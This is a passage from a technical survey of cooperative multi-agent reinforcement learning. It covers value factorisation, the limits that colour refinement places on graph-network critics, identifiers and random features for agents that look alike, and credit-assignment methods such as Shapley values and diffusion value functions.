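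This guarantee does not automatically carry over when Ding and colleagues add such dependencies to QMIX and let the agents maximise their own values in turn. Suppose two agents earn 3 if both play 0, 2 if both play 1, and nothing otherwise. Let q_1 be 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, and let q_2 be the payoff minus q_1. The sum of q_1 and q_2 then equals the payoff exactly and is monotone in both values, but agent 1 chooses 1, agent 2 responds with 1, and they earn 2 instead of the possible 3. To choose well, agent 1 must account for agent 2's response, as it does in Ding and colleagues' table-based algorithm.

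In Ding and colleagues' small games on stars, rings, trees and meshes, policies with the required links reached the best result, while independent policies often got stuck. In a simulation with nine traffic lights, policies with links did only slightly better but learned faster. On a hard StarCraft map, QMIX with a few links did better than ordinary QMIX, but showing each agent all the earlier choices made it worse. Ding and colleagues suggest that this denser version needs more training data.

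### Action nodes without chosen actions

*Action-Graph Policies* instead uses a graph with one node for every action that each agent could take, so ten agents with five actions each give 50 nodes. A node's starting vector encodes the action and the agent's observation. After several rounds of message passing, each agent combines the vectors of its own action nodes into a summary, which it uses to compute its values. All agents then act at the same time.

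The nodes represent available actions, not chosen ones, so the graph is fixed before any agent decides. Each agent's values still depend only on the shared observations and its own action. Message passing between actions may make useful rules easier to learn, but this method also cannot fit the matching game's full table with a monotone mixer.

The main test of Action-Graph Policies has six agents, each with a private random signal between 0 and 1. The team succeeds only if exactly the two agents with the highest signals act. If each agent acts independently with probability 1/3, exactly two act in 32.9% of cases. Action-Graph Policies succeeded in 95.7% of trials, compared with 23.2% to 45.0% for the other methods tested.

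An agent that knows all six signals can tell whether its own is among the top two, so sharing the signals is enough to solve this task. The result is strong evidence that this network learns to use shared observations well, but it does not show that agents need to know each other's current actions. DICG also shares observations and scored no more than 45.0%, so sharing them did not guarantee success. When Gupta and colleagues removed all the edges between agents, performance fell to the level of independent agents. This removed both the teammates' observations and their action nodes, so the test cannot separate their effects.

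The 45.0% came from DCG. Gupta and colleagues attribute the part above 32.9% to factors such as chance and random policies, but the limit for independent agents does not apply to DCG, because its agents exchange messages while choosing. Pair payoffs can lead to the right choice every time. For example, if each acting agent adds 3 plus a tenth of its signal, and every pair of agents that both act subtracts 2, the total is highest when the two agents with the highest signals act. DCG's failures must therefore come from training or from its approximate search.

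### Critics that receive the chosen actions

A graph critic avoids the limit on representation if each node's input includes its agent's chosen action. In the matching game, one round of messages gives each node the other agent's action. Each node can then output 1/2 if the actions match and 0 if they differ, so the outputs sum to the exact value. With larger graphs and more rounds, each output can depend on the actions of many agents at once.

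Each agent can no longer pick its own best action from a list of outputs, because agent i's number changes when its teammates change their actions. To find the best joint action with certainty, the team would in general have to run the critic on every combination of actions.

Training policies with the critic avoids this search. The algorithm can improve each agent's policy by comparing that agent's actions while the others keep theirs, which takes only 50 evaluations for ten agents with five actions each. But changing one agent's action at a time can miss a better joint action. In the three-action game, if both agents choose B, switching alone to A lowers the payoff, so even with a perfect critic neither agent switches, although they would earn 8 if both chose A.

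## What message passing can and cannot tell apart

Even a critic that receives every agent's action must give different outputs for situations with different joint values. If two such situations always produce the same output, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them, however long training lasts. If one is worth 6 and the other 4, and both appear equally often in training, the estimate with the lowest squared error is 5 for both. A graph network can fail in this way even when messages reach every agent, because agents that look alike in every round of message passing end up with the same vector.

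### The colour refinement test

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, also known as colour refinement, shows which situations a graph network cannot separate. It dates from the 1960s and checks whether two graphs might have the same structure. Applied to a team, it has four steps:

1. Give every agent a colour that stands for its observation, so that agents with equal observations have equal colours.
2. For each agent, write down its own colour and the colours of its neighbours, counting repeats but ignoring order.
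3. Assign one new colour to each different entry.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of colours stops growing.

In symbols, with double braces for a collection in which repeats count, agent i's colour changes as follows:

$$c_i^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{Hash}\big(c_i^{(k)},\{\!\{c_j^{(k)}: j\in N(i)\}\!\}\big)$$

Hash is any rule that gives different entries different colours. Suppose three traffic lights in a line have equal queues, so they all start with the same colour. After the first round, the middle light has a different colour from the outer two because it has two neighbours and they have one each. The second round doesn't separate the lights any further, so the test stops.

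If some colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs differ. If all the counts agree, the graphs may still differ, as *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) points out.

Ordinary message passing cannot separate agents that the test leaves with the same colour. At the start, equal colours mean equal observations and therefore equal vectors. Suppose that after k rounds, agents with equal colours have equal vectors. If two agents also share a colour after round k + 1, then they had equal vectors after round k, and their neighbours had the same vectors in the same numbers. The message and update functions therefore have the same inputs for both agents, so both agents get the same new vector. This holds for vectors of any length, any number of rounds and learned attention weights. If two graphs have the same colour counts, any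 readout gives the same output for both.

### A ring and two triangles

Six identical radio stations can be linked in one ring or in two separate triangles, and each station has two neighbours in either layout. Each station chooses one of two channels, and the team earns 1 for every pair of neighbours on different channels. In the ring, the stations can alternate channels and earn 6. In a triangle, at least two stations must share a channel, so each triangle earns at most 2 and the team at most 4.

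In both layouts, colour refinement starts with the same colour for all six stations. Every station has two neighbours of that colour, so round 1 gives all six the same new colour, and every later round does the same. A graph network must therefore give the same estimate of V for the ring and the triangles, although the most the team can earn is 6 on the ring and 4 on the triangles.

Connecting every pair of stations and marking the real links would not help, because each station would have two marked and three unmarked links in either layout. The failure is therefore not caused by distance or by the gap between the triangles.

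A critic that also receives the chosen channels can represent Q exactly for all 64 joint actions in this game. Each node counts its neighbours on the other channel, and half the sum of these counts is the team's reward. Without the actions as input, the network cannot compute the value of the best joint action.

Message passing can distinguish the two layouts if a single station has a different observation. After one round, that station's two neighbours have a colour that no other station has. These two are neighbours of each other in a triangle but not on the ring, so the layouts' colours differ after the second round. Teams whose agents observe their exact positions will seldom meet a case like the original one.

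### Sum, mean and maximum

A network can separate everything that colour refinement separates only if it loses no information when it combines the neighbours' messages. The table shows four sets of incoming messages and four ways to combine them.

| Messages | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Sum of 10^x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 10,100 |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2,000 |
| 2, 4, 4 | 10 | 3.33 | 4 | 20,100 |
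| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 20,200 |

A plain sum gives the same result for the first two rows. If the network first turns each message x into 10^x, the digits of the sum show how often each message occurred, as long as there are fewer than ten messages. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proved that such an encoding always exists when the possible messages form a countable set and the number of messages being summed is bounded. It also introduced a network built on this principle, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN).

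According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), no encoding can make the mean or the maximum lossless. The mean of 10^x is 5,050 for both the first row and the last, because repeating every message once leaves any mean unchanged. A maximum keeps only the largest values. Even when the sum is lossless, the update must keep the agent's own vector distinguishable from its neighbours' messages.

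A mean readout over the whole graph discards the team's size, as in PLATO's critic. PLATO's policy instead summarises the team by the mean, minimum, maximum and average squared deviation, which Saleh Abadi and colleagues chose to make different teams less likely to have the same summary. But all four statistics are the same for (2, 4) and (2, 2, 4, 4). Adding the number of agents as an input would distinguish these two cases.

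Discarding the team's size can also be useful. If the team reward is an average over agents, copying the whole team leaves the joint value unchanged. Taking a mean over agents preserves this property without any training, while a network that takes a sum has to learn to divide by the number of agents.

Experiments haven't found one readout that is best overall. *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine readouts on 16 graph properties, such as whether every node has exactly one outgoing edge. Most worked well on graphs larger than those in training, but they often failed to distinguish graphs that differed by only one or two edges. Attention-based readouts transferred best to new kinds of graphs, while second-order pooling, which also uses products of node features, was better at detecting small differences.

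### How many rounds and how large a vector

*What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) gives four conditions under which message passing can compute anything a computer could compute from the same graph. The network needs enough rounds for information to cross the graph, large enough vectors, and powerful enough functions in each round, and the nodes must be able to tell each other apart. The ring and the triangles don't meet the last condition.

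Loukas also proved lower bounds that hold even if the nodes have unique names and each round can apply any function. In the table, n is the number of nodes, d is the number of rounds, and w is the number of entries in a node's vector, with about log n bits per entry. The expressions show how fast the requirement grows, up to a constant factor.

| Task | Minimum growth |
|---|---|
| Find the largest set of nodes with no two linked | d·w ~ n²/log² n, for fixed w |
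| Find the greatest distance between any two nodes | d·w ~ n/log n |
| Estimate that distance to within a factor of 3/2 | d·w ~ √n/log n |
| Find the shortest path between two nodes | d·√w ~ √n/log n |

The first task arises in a simple team problem. Suppose radio stations share one channel, and the team earns 1 for each station that broadcasts and loses 2 for each pair of neighbours that both broadcast. The best joint actions are exactly the largest sets of stations in which no two are neighbours. A network whose per-agent values lead greedy agents to a best joint action must therefore solve the first task. If its vectors have a fixed size, doubling the number of stations requires nearly four times as many rounds of message passing. QGNN, SACHI and PLATO's critic all use two rounds, whatever the size of the team.

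These are worst-case bounds for networks without a readout. They show that, for each graph size, a network that is too small fails on at least one graph, but a much smaller network may be enough for typical teams. Because the constants are unknown, the bounds also don't give a minimum number of rounds for a team of ten.

Later work examined how large a network must be just to match colour refinement. *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (2022) reduced the necessary size exponentially by drawing the network at random from a suitable distribution. But such results allow a different network for each graph size.

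*Lost in Aggregation* (Rosenbluth, 2026) shows that a single network that aggregates by sum, mean or maximum cannot match colour refinement on graphs of every size. If all nodes start out identical, each aggregate over n nodes fits into roughly log n bits. With a fixed number of rounds, a node's output depends on a fixed number of these aggregates, so on c·log n bits for some constant c, and it can take at most about n^c values. Just two rounds of colour refinement produce a number of colours that grows exponentially with n.

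A value network that is accurate for teams of ten may thus be unable to make all the distinctions that teams of a hundred require, even with more training. One remedy is to use more rounds for larger teams. In *Repetition Makes Perfect*, Rosenbluth and Grohe proved that a network that repeats the same layers, using only sums and a standard activation function, can compute anything colour refinement permits.

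### Identical agents that must act differently

Two identical robots have to guard two doors, and the team earns 1 only if they choose different doors. If both robots have the same observation and the same neighbours, a shared network gives them the same action values. If each then takes the action with the highest value and they break ties by the same rule, both choose the same door and the team earns nothing. If each flips a coin to choose a door instead, they succeed half the time.

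As in the matching game, a critic that receives both actions can represent the payoff, so the problem is choosing the actions. The previous section showed that shared histories are enough for a good joint choice, but only if the network can distinguish agents that must act differently.

*Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Barrett and Pretorius, 2022) states this limit as a theorem about agents that exchange messages through a graph network and share its weights. Two such agents get the same output if they have the same observation and occupy equivalent positions in the graph. Positions are equivalent if some relabelling of the agents moves one to the other and leaves all the links unchanged.

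The published condition requires two agents to have equal observations and equivalent positions in the graph, which is too weak to guarantee that message passing gives them the same result. Suppose four traffic lights stand in a line with 4, 1, 2 and 4 waiting cars. The two outer lights have equal queues and equivalent positions, but adding each one's count to its neighbour's gives 5 for one and 6 for the other. The published proof swaps only the two agents being compared. However, a relabelling of the graph that maps one to the other may have to move other agents too, and it must preserve every agent's observation.

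With that correction, the proof is short. If a relabelling moves agent i to agent j's position and leaves all links and observations unchanged, the network's input stays the same, and so does its output. But relabelling the agents also relabels their outputs, so the output for i must now appear at j. The two outputs are therefore equal. Colour refinement gives a slightly stronger result, because equal colours are enough to guarantee equal outputs. For example, a station on a ring of six gets the same values as one in a separate triangle, although no relabelling of the whole graph exchanges them.

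Giving each agent its own network weights would also break the tie, but the agents would no longer learn from each other's experience, and a new agent would need a new network.

### Identifiers and random features

Morris and colleagues examine two remedies that require less computation. One adds a unique identifier to each agent's observation, and the other adds random numbers drawn independently for each agent. In the door problem, the robot with the higher number can take the first door and the other robot the second.

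Either remedy also separates the ring from the triangles. Once the stations have different numbers, two rounds of messages are enough to show whether each station's two neighbours are linked to each other.

The theorems cover any target function f that gives each agent a number and respects relabelling. For every maximum team size and all ε, δ > 0, there is a network with random features whose output X_i satisfies the following for every graph G up to that size and every agent i:

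$$\Pr\big(|f(G)_i-X_i(G)|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

With identifiers, a network exists whose error is at most ε every time. Two further theorems cover identical agents. For each group of agents in equivalent positions, a network can hand out any prescribed collection of outputs, one to each agent. The proof constructs such a network:

1. It computes which group each agent belongs to and keeps the agent's random number or identifier.
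2. In each of n further rounds, it finds the agent with the highest remaining number and gives it the next unused output from its group's list.
3. A final step discards everything except the assigned outputs.

These guarantees hold only for teams up to a maximum size, and the network may have to be very large. If its layers are ordinary neural networks, the target function must be continuous. The guarantees also assume that every agent receives a summary of the whole team in each round, which agents with only a few links may be unable to obtain.

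The theorems don't guarantee that training will find such a network. A network given identifiers has to learn that the numbering is arbitrary, and the number of possible numberings grows factorially with the size of the team. Random features avoid a fixed numbering, but the network then gives slightly different values for the same situation each time, which adds noise to the Bellman targets.

### How memory helps

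Agents with memory can sometimes become different without identifiers. Two identical agents start with the same probabilities for each action, but if they choose at random, they will sometimes pick different actions. If each observes its own last action, their memories then differ, and their later choices can too. In the door problem, if the robots flip coins until they choose different doors and then keep those choices, they succeed within five steps with probability 31/32. They need to know when their choices differ, which they can learn from a message or the reward.

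The theorem still applies at every step, but memory counts as part of the observation, so agents with different memories are no longer identical. Identical agents need random choices to develop different memories, because their memories stay identical if they always take their highest-valued actions. Value-based agents explore at random during training but usually act greedily afterwards, so they can lose this advantage once the team is deployed.

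### Experiments with six communication methods

Morris and colleagues tested the two remedies on six methods. DGN learns action values, as in Q-learning. The other five, CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC, T-IC3Net and MAGIC, train policies with memory. All six used four rounds of messages. Random numbers made up 25% or 75% of the agents' input. Each result is the best score reached during training, averaged over five or ten runs.

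Two of the tasks were designed to require these remedies. In Box Pushing, robots start attached to either one large box or two small ones, and can communicate only with adjacent robots. Four robots can move a small box if they all make a normal move in the same direction. Moving the large box takes eight robots, and they have to make a "power" move. Colour refinement cannot distinguish the communication graphs of the two cases. Random exploration almost never moves the large box, so training included expert demonstrations.

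In Drone Scatter, four drones search a uniform field for a hidden target. They see only the ground directly below them and earn rewards for spreading out. Two standard tasks don't obviously need either remedy. In Predator-Prey, five agents have to find a stationary prey, and in Traffic Junction, cars have to cross an intersection without colliding.

| Task and measure | Method | Unmodified | Identifiers | 25% random | 75% random |
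|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Pushing, share cleared | DGN | 0.603 | 0.756 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| | MAGIC | 0.958 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.975 |
| | IC3Net | 0.490 | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.340 |
| Drone Scatter, greedy, average distance between drones | IC3Net | 7.69 | 14.09 | – | 11.00 |
| | DGN | 3.22 | 4.43 | – | 3.71 |
| Predator-Prey, success rate | CommNet | 0.880 | 0.908 | 0.476 | 0.194 |
| | IC3Net | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.454 |
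| Traffic Junction (medium), success rate | DGN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.619 | 0.062 |

DGN's rise from 0.603 to 0.957 in Box Pushing is the clearest evidence that the limit can matter in practice. The unmodified DGN's 0.603 is about what one would expect from agents that can't tell the two cases apart. If both cases are equally common, a policy that always assumes the same kind of box clears half the boxes on average. But the reported score is the best of many evaluations of 100 episodes each, and this policy's best score in 30 such evaluations would typically be about 0.6.

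With 25% random features, the average also rose for the five other methods, but most of these gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Those methods could also solve the task another way, because agents with memory can alternate normal and power moves and so shift either kind of box every second step without identifying it. This probably explains part of the 0.958 that MAGIC reached without any modification.

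Identifiers worked best in Drone Scatter. They increased the distance between IC3Net's drones under greedy choice from 7.69 to 14.09, and reduced the time to find the target from 13.3 steps to 10.1. Random features also clearly increased the greedy distance for IC3Net and its relative T-IC3Net. They did not spread TarMAC's drones further apart, but reduced their time to find the target from 13.7 steps to 12.2. Without either remedy, all five methods with memory except TarMAC spread out further when they chose actions at random than when they chose greedily, as the explanation above predicts. With or without identifiers, DGN's drones stayed closer together than drones moving at random, which averaged a distance of 5.8, so being able to tell agents apart did not ensure that DGN learned to separate them.

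On the standard tasks, identifiers usually made little difference, although IC3Net's success in the medium Traffic Junction fell from 0.971 to 0.804. Random features could be very harmful. With 75% of the input random, CommNet's success in Predator-Prey fell from 0.88 to 0.19, and DGN almost never succeeded in Traffic Junction. The theorems guarantee that good networks exist with these inputs too, so the losses must come from training. Morris and colleagues note that networks with random features learn more slowly, which is a particular problem when rewards are rare.

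### Does more separating power help?

Some graph networks can tell apart graphs that colour refinement cannot, for example by computing vectors for pairs or triples of nodes. Bahi notes that the computing resources they need grow quickly with the size of these groups. Ten agents form 1,000 ordered triples, counting those that repeat an agent, and a hundred agents form a million.

Outside multi-agent learning, most standard tasks don't need this extra power. Zopf (2022) found in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* that colour refinement identifies almost every graph in most common datasets. Some more powerful networks still perform better on these datasets.

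*What Expressivity Theory Misses* (Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2025) offers an explanation. It tested networks on listing the members of a ring in a graph whose nodes all had unique labels. In theory, every network at least as powerful as colour refinement could do this, but results varied widely, and networks with built-in information about rings did best. Such networks also did well on a molecule dataset in which colour refinement already separates nearly all the graphs. Since there were almost no more graphs to separate, their advantage there seems to come from making rings easier to find.

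Kemper and colleagues also found that with more rounds, most networks became worse at the simple task of outputting a node's own starting features, although colour refinement never loses them. An agent's own observation often matters most for its value, which is a good reason for QGNN to give its final network the starting vector as well as the result of the messages.

Extra power can even reduce accuracy on new data. In *Graph Representational Learning* (2025), Maskey, Paolino and colleagues trained increasingly powerful networks to classify graphs by their number of cycles. Networks that received cycle counts as extra input did best on new graphs, while the most powerful ones overfitted. Their bound on the error for new graphs has one term that grows with the network's complexity and another that grows with the distance between training and test graphs. A more powerful network therefore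 helps only if it makes graphs with the same label look more alike, or if there is enough data to make up for its complexity.

These studies mostly concern molecules and artificial graphs, so they provide little evidence of how often the limit affects teams of agents. Bahi recommends checking whether separating power is the bottleneck before adding more of it. For a team, one could run colour refinement on recorded situations and compare the average returns of those that end with the same colours. If the averages differ clearly under the same policy, it is worth trying identifiers or a small share of random features. If almost every situation has its own colours, poor estimates must have another cause.

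## Whether an agent's value reflects its own contribution

A network can distinguish every situation and estimate the joint value without error, but still give no information about each agent's contribution. For example, a critic might output one number per agent and average these numbers to estimate V. If every agent's number equals V, the average is exactly right, but an agent that did all the work has the same number as one that did nothing.

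Action values have the same problem. Suppose again that agent 1 earns the team 10 by pulling one lever and agent 2 earns it 1 by pulling another. Each agent could predict the team's total assuming the other pulls. Agent 1 would then predict 11 if it pulls and 1 if it doesn't, and agent 2 would predict 11 if it pulls and 10 if it doesn't. Both prefer to pull, so IGM holds, but both best values are 11. Kortvelesy and Prorok accept this kind of factorisation, in which every agent predicts the team value, as valid. At the other extreme, Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021) point out in *Locality Matters* that one agent can always receive the whole team reward and the others nothing.

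Estimating each agent's contribution is an identification problem because the training data determine the team's total value but not each agent's share of it, and more data of the same kind do not help.

If the mixer is a sum, training does determine part of each agent's value. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, treat each update as a least-squares fit to targets y, the reward plus the discounted next value. They assume that the agents chose their actions independently in the data and that every joint action can occur. If every agent also observes the state s, the fitted values are

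$$q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a_i]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid s]+w_i(s),\qquad \sum_i w_i(s)=0$$

The first term averages over what the teammates did, and the second is a baseline common to all agents. In the lever game, if each agent pulls half the time and the w_i are zero, agent 1's values are 7.75 for pulling and −2.25 for not pulling, and agent 2's are 3.25 and 2.25. The differences, 10 and 1, match the agents' true contributions.

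The w_i are the arbitrary offsets between agents that are possible in any sum, and they can differ from state to state. Wang and colleagues set them aside because they don't affect which of an agent's actions has the highest value. But they matter to anyone who reads the values as credit, because an agent's value can rise from one state to the next without any change in what the agent contributes.

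### What limited views and shared weights can settle

Kortvelesy and Prorok expect a graph network to find local contributions. Many joint values are made up of parts that each depend on only a few agents, because distant agents often don't affect one another. A network whose agents have small receptive fields has to build its estimate from such parts.

For example, suppose two distant traffic lights have queues x_1 and x_2 that vary independently, and V = −x_1 − x_2. Each light's value q_i depends only on its own queue, and the mixer adds the two values. When x_1 changes alone, only q_1 can change, so every exact fit has q_1 = −x_1 + c and q_2 = −x_2 − c for some constant c. If both lights receive both queue lengths, q_1 = −x_1 − x_2 and q_2 = 0 fits equally well. Small receptive fields therefore determine which agent gets credit for information that only one agent receives, but credit for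 information that several agents receive can still go to any of them.

The argument assumes that the joint value splits into parts that fit inside the receptive fields, and that the observations vary separately. If the two queues always had the same length, q_1 = −2x_1 and q_2 = 0 would fit too, even with separate views. Even when both assumptions hold, an agent's value in an additive fit reflects what its observations predict rather than what the agent caused. If light 2 releases cars at a bad moment, light 1 observes the resulting queue and its value falls. In QGNN's StarCraft and coalition tests, all agents could exchange messages, so every receptive field covered the whole team and this argument did not apply.

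Shared weights are a second restriction, because if all agents use the same function, one of two identical agents can't receive all the credit. *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models* (Chong, Grasselli and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem in chemistry. Its models predict the energy of a molecule or material as a sum of one term per atom, although only the total is rigorously defined.

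Team rewards alone may not determine how much each agent contributes. Suppose every team in the training data has two drones and one ground robot and earns 12. If a team's value is the sum of d for each drone and g for each ground robot, the data show only that 2d + g = 12, so d = 6 and g = 0 fits as well as d = 0 and g = 12. Adding a team of three drones that earns 9 determines both values, d = 3 and g = 6.

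Chong and colleagues measure how firmly the data fix a local prediction by forcing it away from its fitted value and observing how sharply the training error rises. They call this the local prediction rigidity. For a model that is linear in its features, the rigidity of term k is

$$\mathrm{LPR}_k=\frac{1}{x_k\,C^{-1}x_k^{\top}},\qquad C=X^{\top}X$$

Here x_k is the row of features for term k, and X has one row of summed features per training total. With only mixed teams, C has no inverse and the rigidity is 0 for both kinds of robot. Adding the drone-only team raises it to 9 for drones and 0.69 for ground robots. In this linear case, the rigidity depends on which teams are in the data, not on what they earned. This suggests that a value network needs training on teams of varied composition for its per-agent values to be meaningful. Unique identifiers, one of the remedies in the previous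 section, weaken the restriction because they let the shared function treat every agent differently.

A designer can also build in a preference for how credit is divided. Zohar and colleagues trained a network to split a team reward in a task where two agents could reach a landmark and the team received 1 whether one or both covered it. With one term per agent, the network wrongly predicted 2 when both agents stood on the landmark. Adding a term for the pair corrected the total, but both individual terms came out as zero. The individual terms became informative once the pair term carried a small penalty. The team reward was the same throughout, so this change in credit came from the penalty.

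### The Estimate Game

In most tasks nobody knows the agents' true contributions, so there is nothing to check the learned values against. Kortvelesy and Prorok designed the Estimate Game to provide known local rewards. Each of eight agents observes its own number x_i between 0 and 1, and a random graph with an edge density of 20% links the agents. Agent i has to guess a hidden target that depends on its own number and its neighbours' numbers:

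$$y_i=0.5+2\Big(0.3\,(x_i-0.5)+0.7\,\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}(x_j-0.5)\Big)$$

For an agent with 0.6 whose neighbours have 0.2 and 0.4, the target is 0.5 + 2(0.03 − 0.14) = 0.28. The formula can give results from −0.5 to 1.5, but the paper places the targets between 0 and 1, so the game presumably clips them. The ten actions are the intervals 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Choosing the right interval gives a local reward of 0, and any other choice gives minus the distance from the target to the chosen interval. If the agent above chose 0.5 to 0.6, its local reward would be −0.22. The team reward is the lowest of the eight local rewards, and the agents learn only from that.

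Training does not determine the scale or offset of the learned values, so Kortvelesy and Prorok compared them with the true local rewards using correlation, which ignores both. The table gives the highest correlation reached during training, averaged over at least ten runs.

| Method | Messages while acting | Correlation with local rewards |
|---|---|---|
| QGNN | Two rounds along the game's graph | 0.83 |
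| QMIX-Att-Graph | One attention layer along the game's graph | 0.64 |
| QMIX-Att | One attention layer over all agents | 0.28 |
| VDN, QMIX and GraphMIX | None | At most 0.27 |

QGNN was also the only method to reach the highest possible team reward, 0. Its result shows that training on a team reward alone can produce values that closely follow local rewards.

The differences between methods are harder to interpret. An agent that can't work out its target can't predict its own reward either, so the correlation reflects both how well a method solved the task and how it divided the credit. Full attention supplies every agent's number but does not mark which agents are neighbours. The rise from 0.28 to 0.64 may therefore come from knowing the graph, rather than from small receptive fields helping to separate contributions.

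The game also suits QGNN unusually well. A one-step graph computation generates the targets, QGNN passes messages along the same graph, and its mixer can approximate a minimum function. If the mixer were exactly a minimum, the true local rewards would fit the targets exactly. The experiment shows what is possible when the designer knows the graph and the mixer can take the right form. In a task where the graph and the right form of mixer are both unknown, the same network might divide the credit quite differently.

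### Shapley values and the plain sum

Even if the values correlated perfectly with local rewards, they would not measure each agent's contribution. Suppose three agents play a similar game and miss their targets by 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the team reward is −0.3. Agent 2's local reward is −0.1, but the team reward would still be −0.3 if agent 2 had guessed correctly.

The Shapley value takes into account that it might have made a difference alongside other teammates. Let v(C) be the team's result when the agents in the set C act as they did and the others take a default action, minus the result when everyone takes the default. Garrido-Merchán gives the standard formula:

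$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\not\ni i}p(C)\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big],\qquad p(C)=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|C|}}$$

The sum covers every set C of agent i's teammates, including the empty set. The bracket is what agent i adds to C, and p(C) is the probability that exactly the agents in C come before i in a random order. If the default is a correct guess, v(C) is minus the largest error in C, and the three measures give different answers:

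| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reward | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Difference reward | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Shapley value | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.3 |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a team's result that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the result, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares for two tasks combined are the sums of the shares for each. An exact fit with a sum mixer guarantees only the first condition, which equal shares of −0.1 would also meet.

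Kortvelesy and Prorok's Shapley argument for a simple mixer rests on that first condition, but an agent's Shapley value also depends on its teammates' current actions. If agent 2's error grows from 0.1 to 0.3 because it guesses differently, agent 1's Shapley value changes from −0.25 to −0.15, even though agent 1's action and everyone's observations stay the same. QGNN's agents choose their actions using values that can't reflect this change. The argument does work for a critic that receives the joint action, although the Shapley values are then only one of many ways to divide the team's value exactly among the agents.

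Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. For each agent, the formula covers 2^(n−1) sets of teammates, or 512 for a team of ten, so most methods use a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the unstable training of earlier Shapley-based methods to the need to learn values for so many sets. Its method trains the agents' values to meet the Shapley conditions instead of computing the formula.

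### Values defined through local rewards

Another approach defines what each agent's value means before training starts. It needs a separate reward R_i for every agent, and the team reward is the sum or average of these rewards.

*GRA* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines agent i's local value as the expected discounted sum of the rewards that agent i can influence, including its own. If agent i changes its policy while the others keep theirs, the omitted rewards stay the same, so its local value changes by exactly as much as the team's. Leaving those rewards out therefore removes noise without changing what the agent should learn. The equality holds only if agent i also cannot influence the omitted rewards at any later step, but the published test for influence covers only rewards in the same step.

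Influence often takes time to spread. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that it travels at most one edge of the influence graph per step, and that the team reward is the average of the local rewards. The local value then needs to count, at time t, only the rewards of agents within t + 1 edges:

$$V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\frac1n\sum_{j\in N_i^{t+1}}R_j^t\;\Big|\;s^0=s\Big]$$

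N_i^{t+1} is the set of agents that agent i can reach in t+1 edges. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) extends the idea to graphs that change over time. Its method traces the links in each recorded episode and ignores another agent's rewards until agent i's influence could have reached that agent. Ignoring those rewards leaves the policy gradient unchanged.

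The number of rewards to count can grow quickly. Suppose each agent influences itself and two others, the graph has no loops apart from these self-links, and every agent earns 1 per step. An agent can reach 3 agents after one step and 2,047 after ten. With γ = 0.9 and no division by n, the first step adds 2.7 to the local value and the tenth adds about 714, so the total grows without bound on an unlimited graph. Rashwan and colleagues give a general version of this example, which omits the factor 1/n in their own definition. With that factor, the local value in a finite team stays bounded, but it soon includes nearly everyone's rewards and is then almost as noisy as the team value.

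### The Diffusion Value Function

Rashwan and colleagues propose the Diffusion Value Function as an alternative. It splits each reward equally among the agents that directly influence the agent earning it, and repeats the split once for every step of delay. Let A_ij be 1 if agent i influences agent j and 0 otherwise, with A_ii = 1 for every agent. D is the diagonal matrix whose entry D_jj counts the agents that influence agent j, and R^t is the vector of local rewards at time t. The vector of diffusion values is

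$$V_D(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Gamma^{t+1}R^t\;\Big|\;s^0=s\Big],\qquad \Gamma=\gamma A D^{-1}$$

Suppose three agents stand in a line, neighbours influence each other, and agent 3 earns a reward of 1. Agents 2 and 3 both influence agent 3, so each gets half. In the next split, agent 3's half again goes to agents 2 and 3, while agent 2's half goes to all three agents. Before discounting, the shares are:

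| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as earned | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one split | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After two splits | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| After very many splits | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |

With γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 1 for agent 3 adds (0, 0.45, 0.45) to the three diffusion values. The same reward one step later adds about (0.14, 0.34, 0.34).

Each column of AD^{-1} sums to 1, because it splits all of one agent's reward. Splitting therefore moves rewards between agents without changing their total, and each application of Γ multiplies that total by γ. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, the entries of Γ^{t+1}R^t add up to at most γ^{t+1}nR_max in absolute value. These bounds form a geometric series, so the infinite sum converges.

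The same property explains why the average diffusion value equals the team value. In symbols, with **1** for a vector of ones, **1**^⊤Γ^{t+1} = γ^{t+1}**1**^⊤, and therefore

$$\frac1n\mathbf 1^{\top}V_D(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\frac1n\mathbf 1^{\top}R^t\;\Big|\;s^0=s\Big]=V(s)$$

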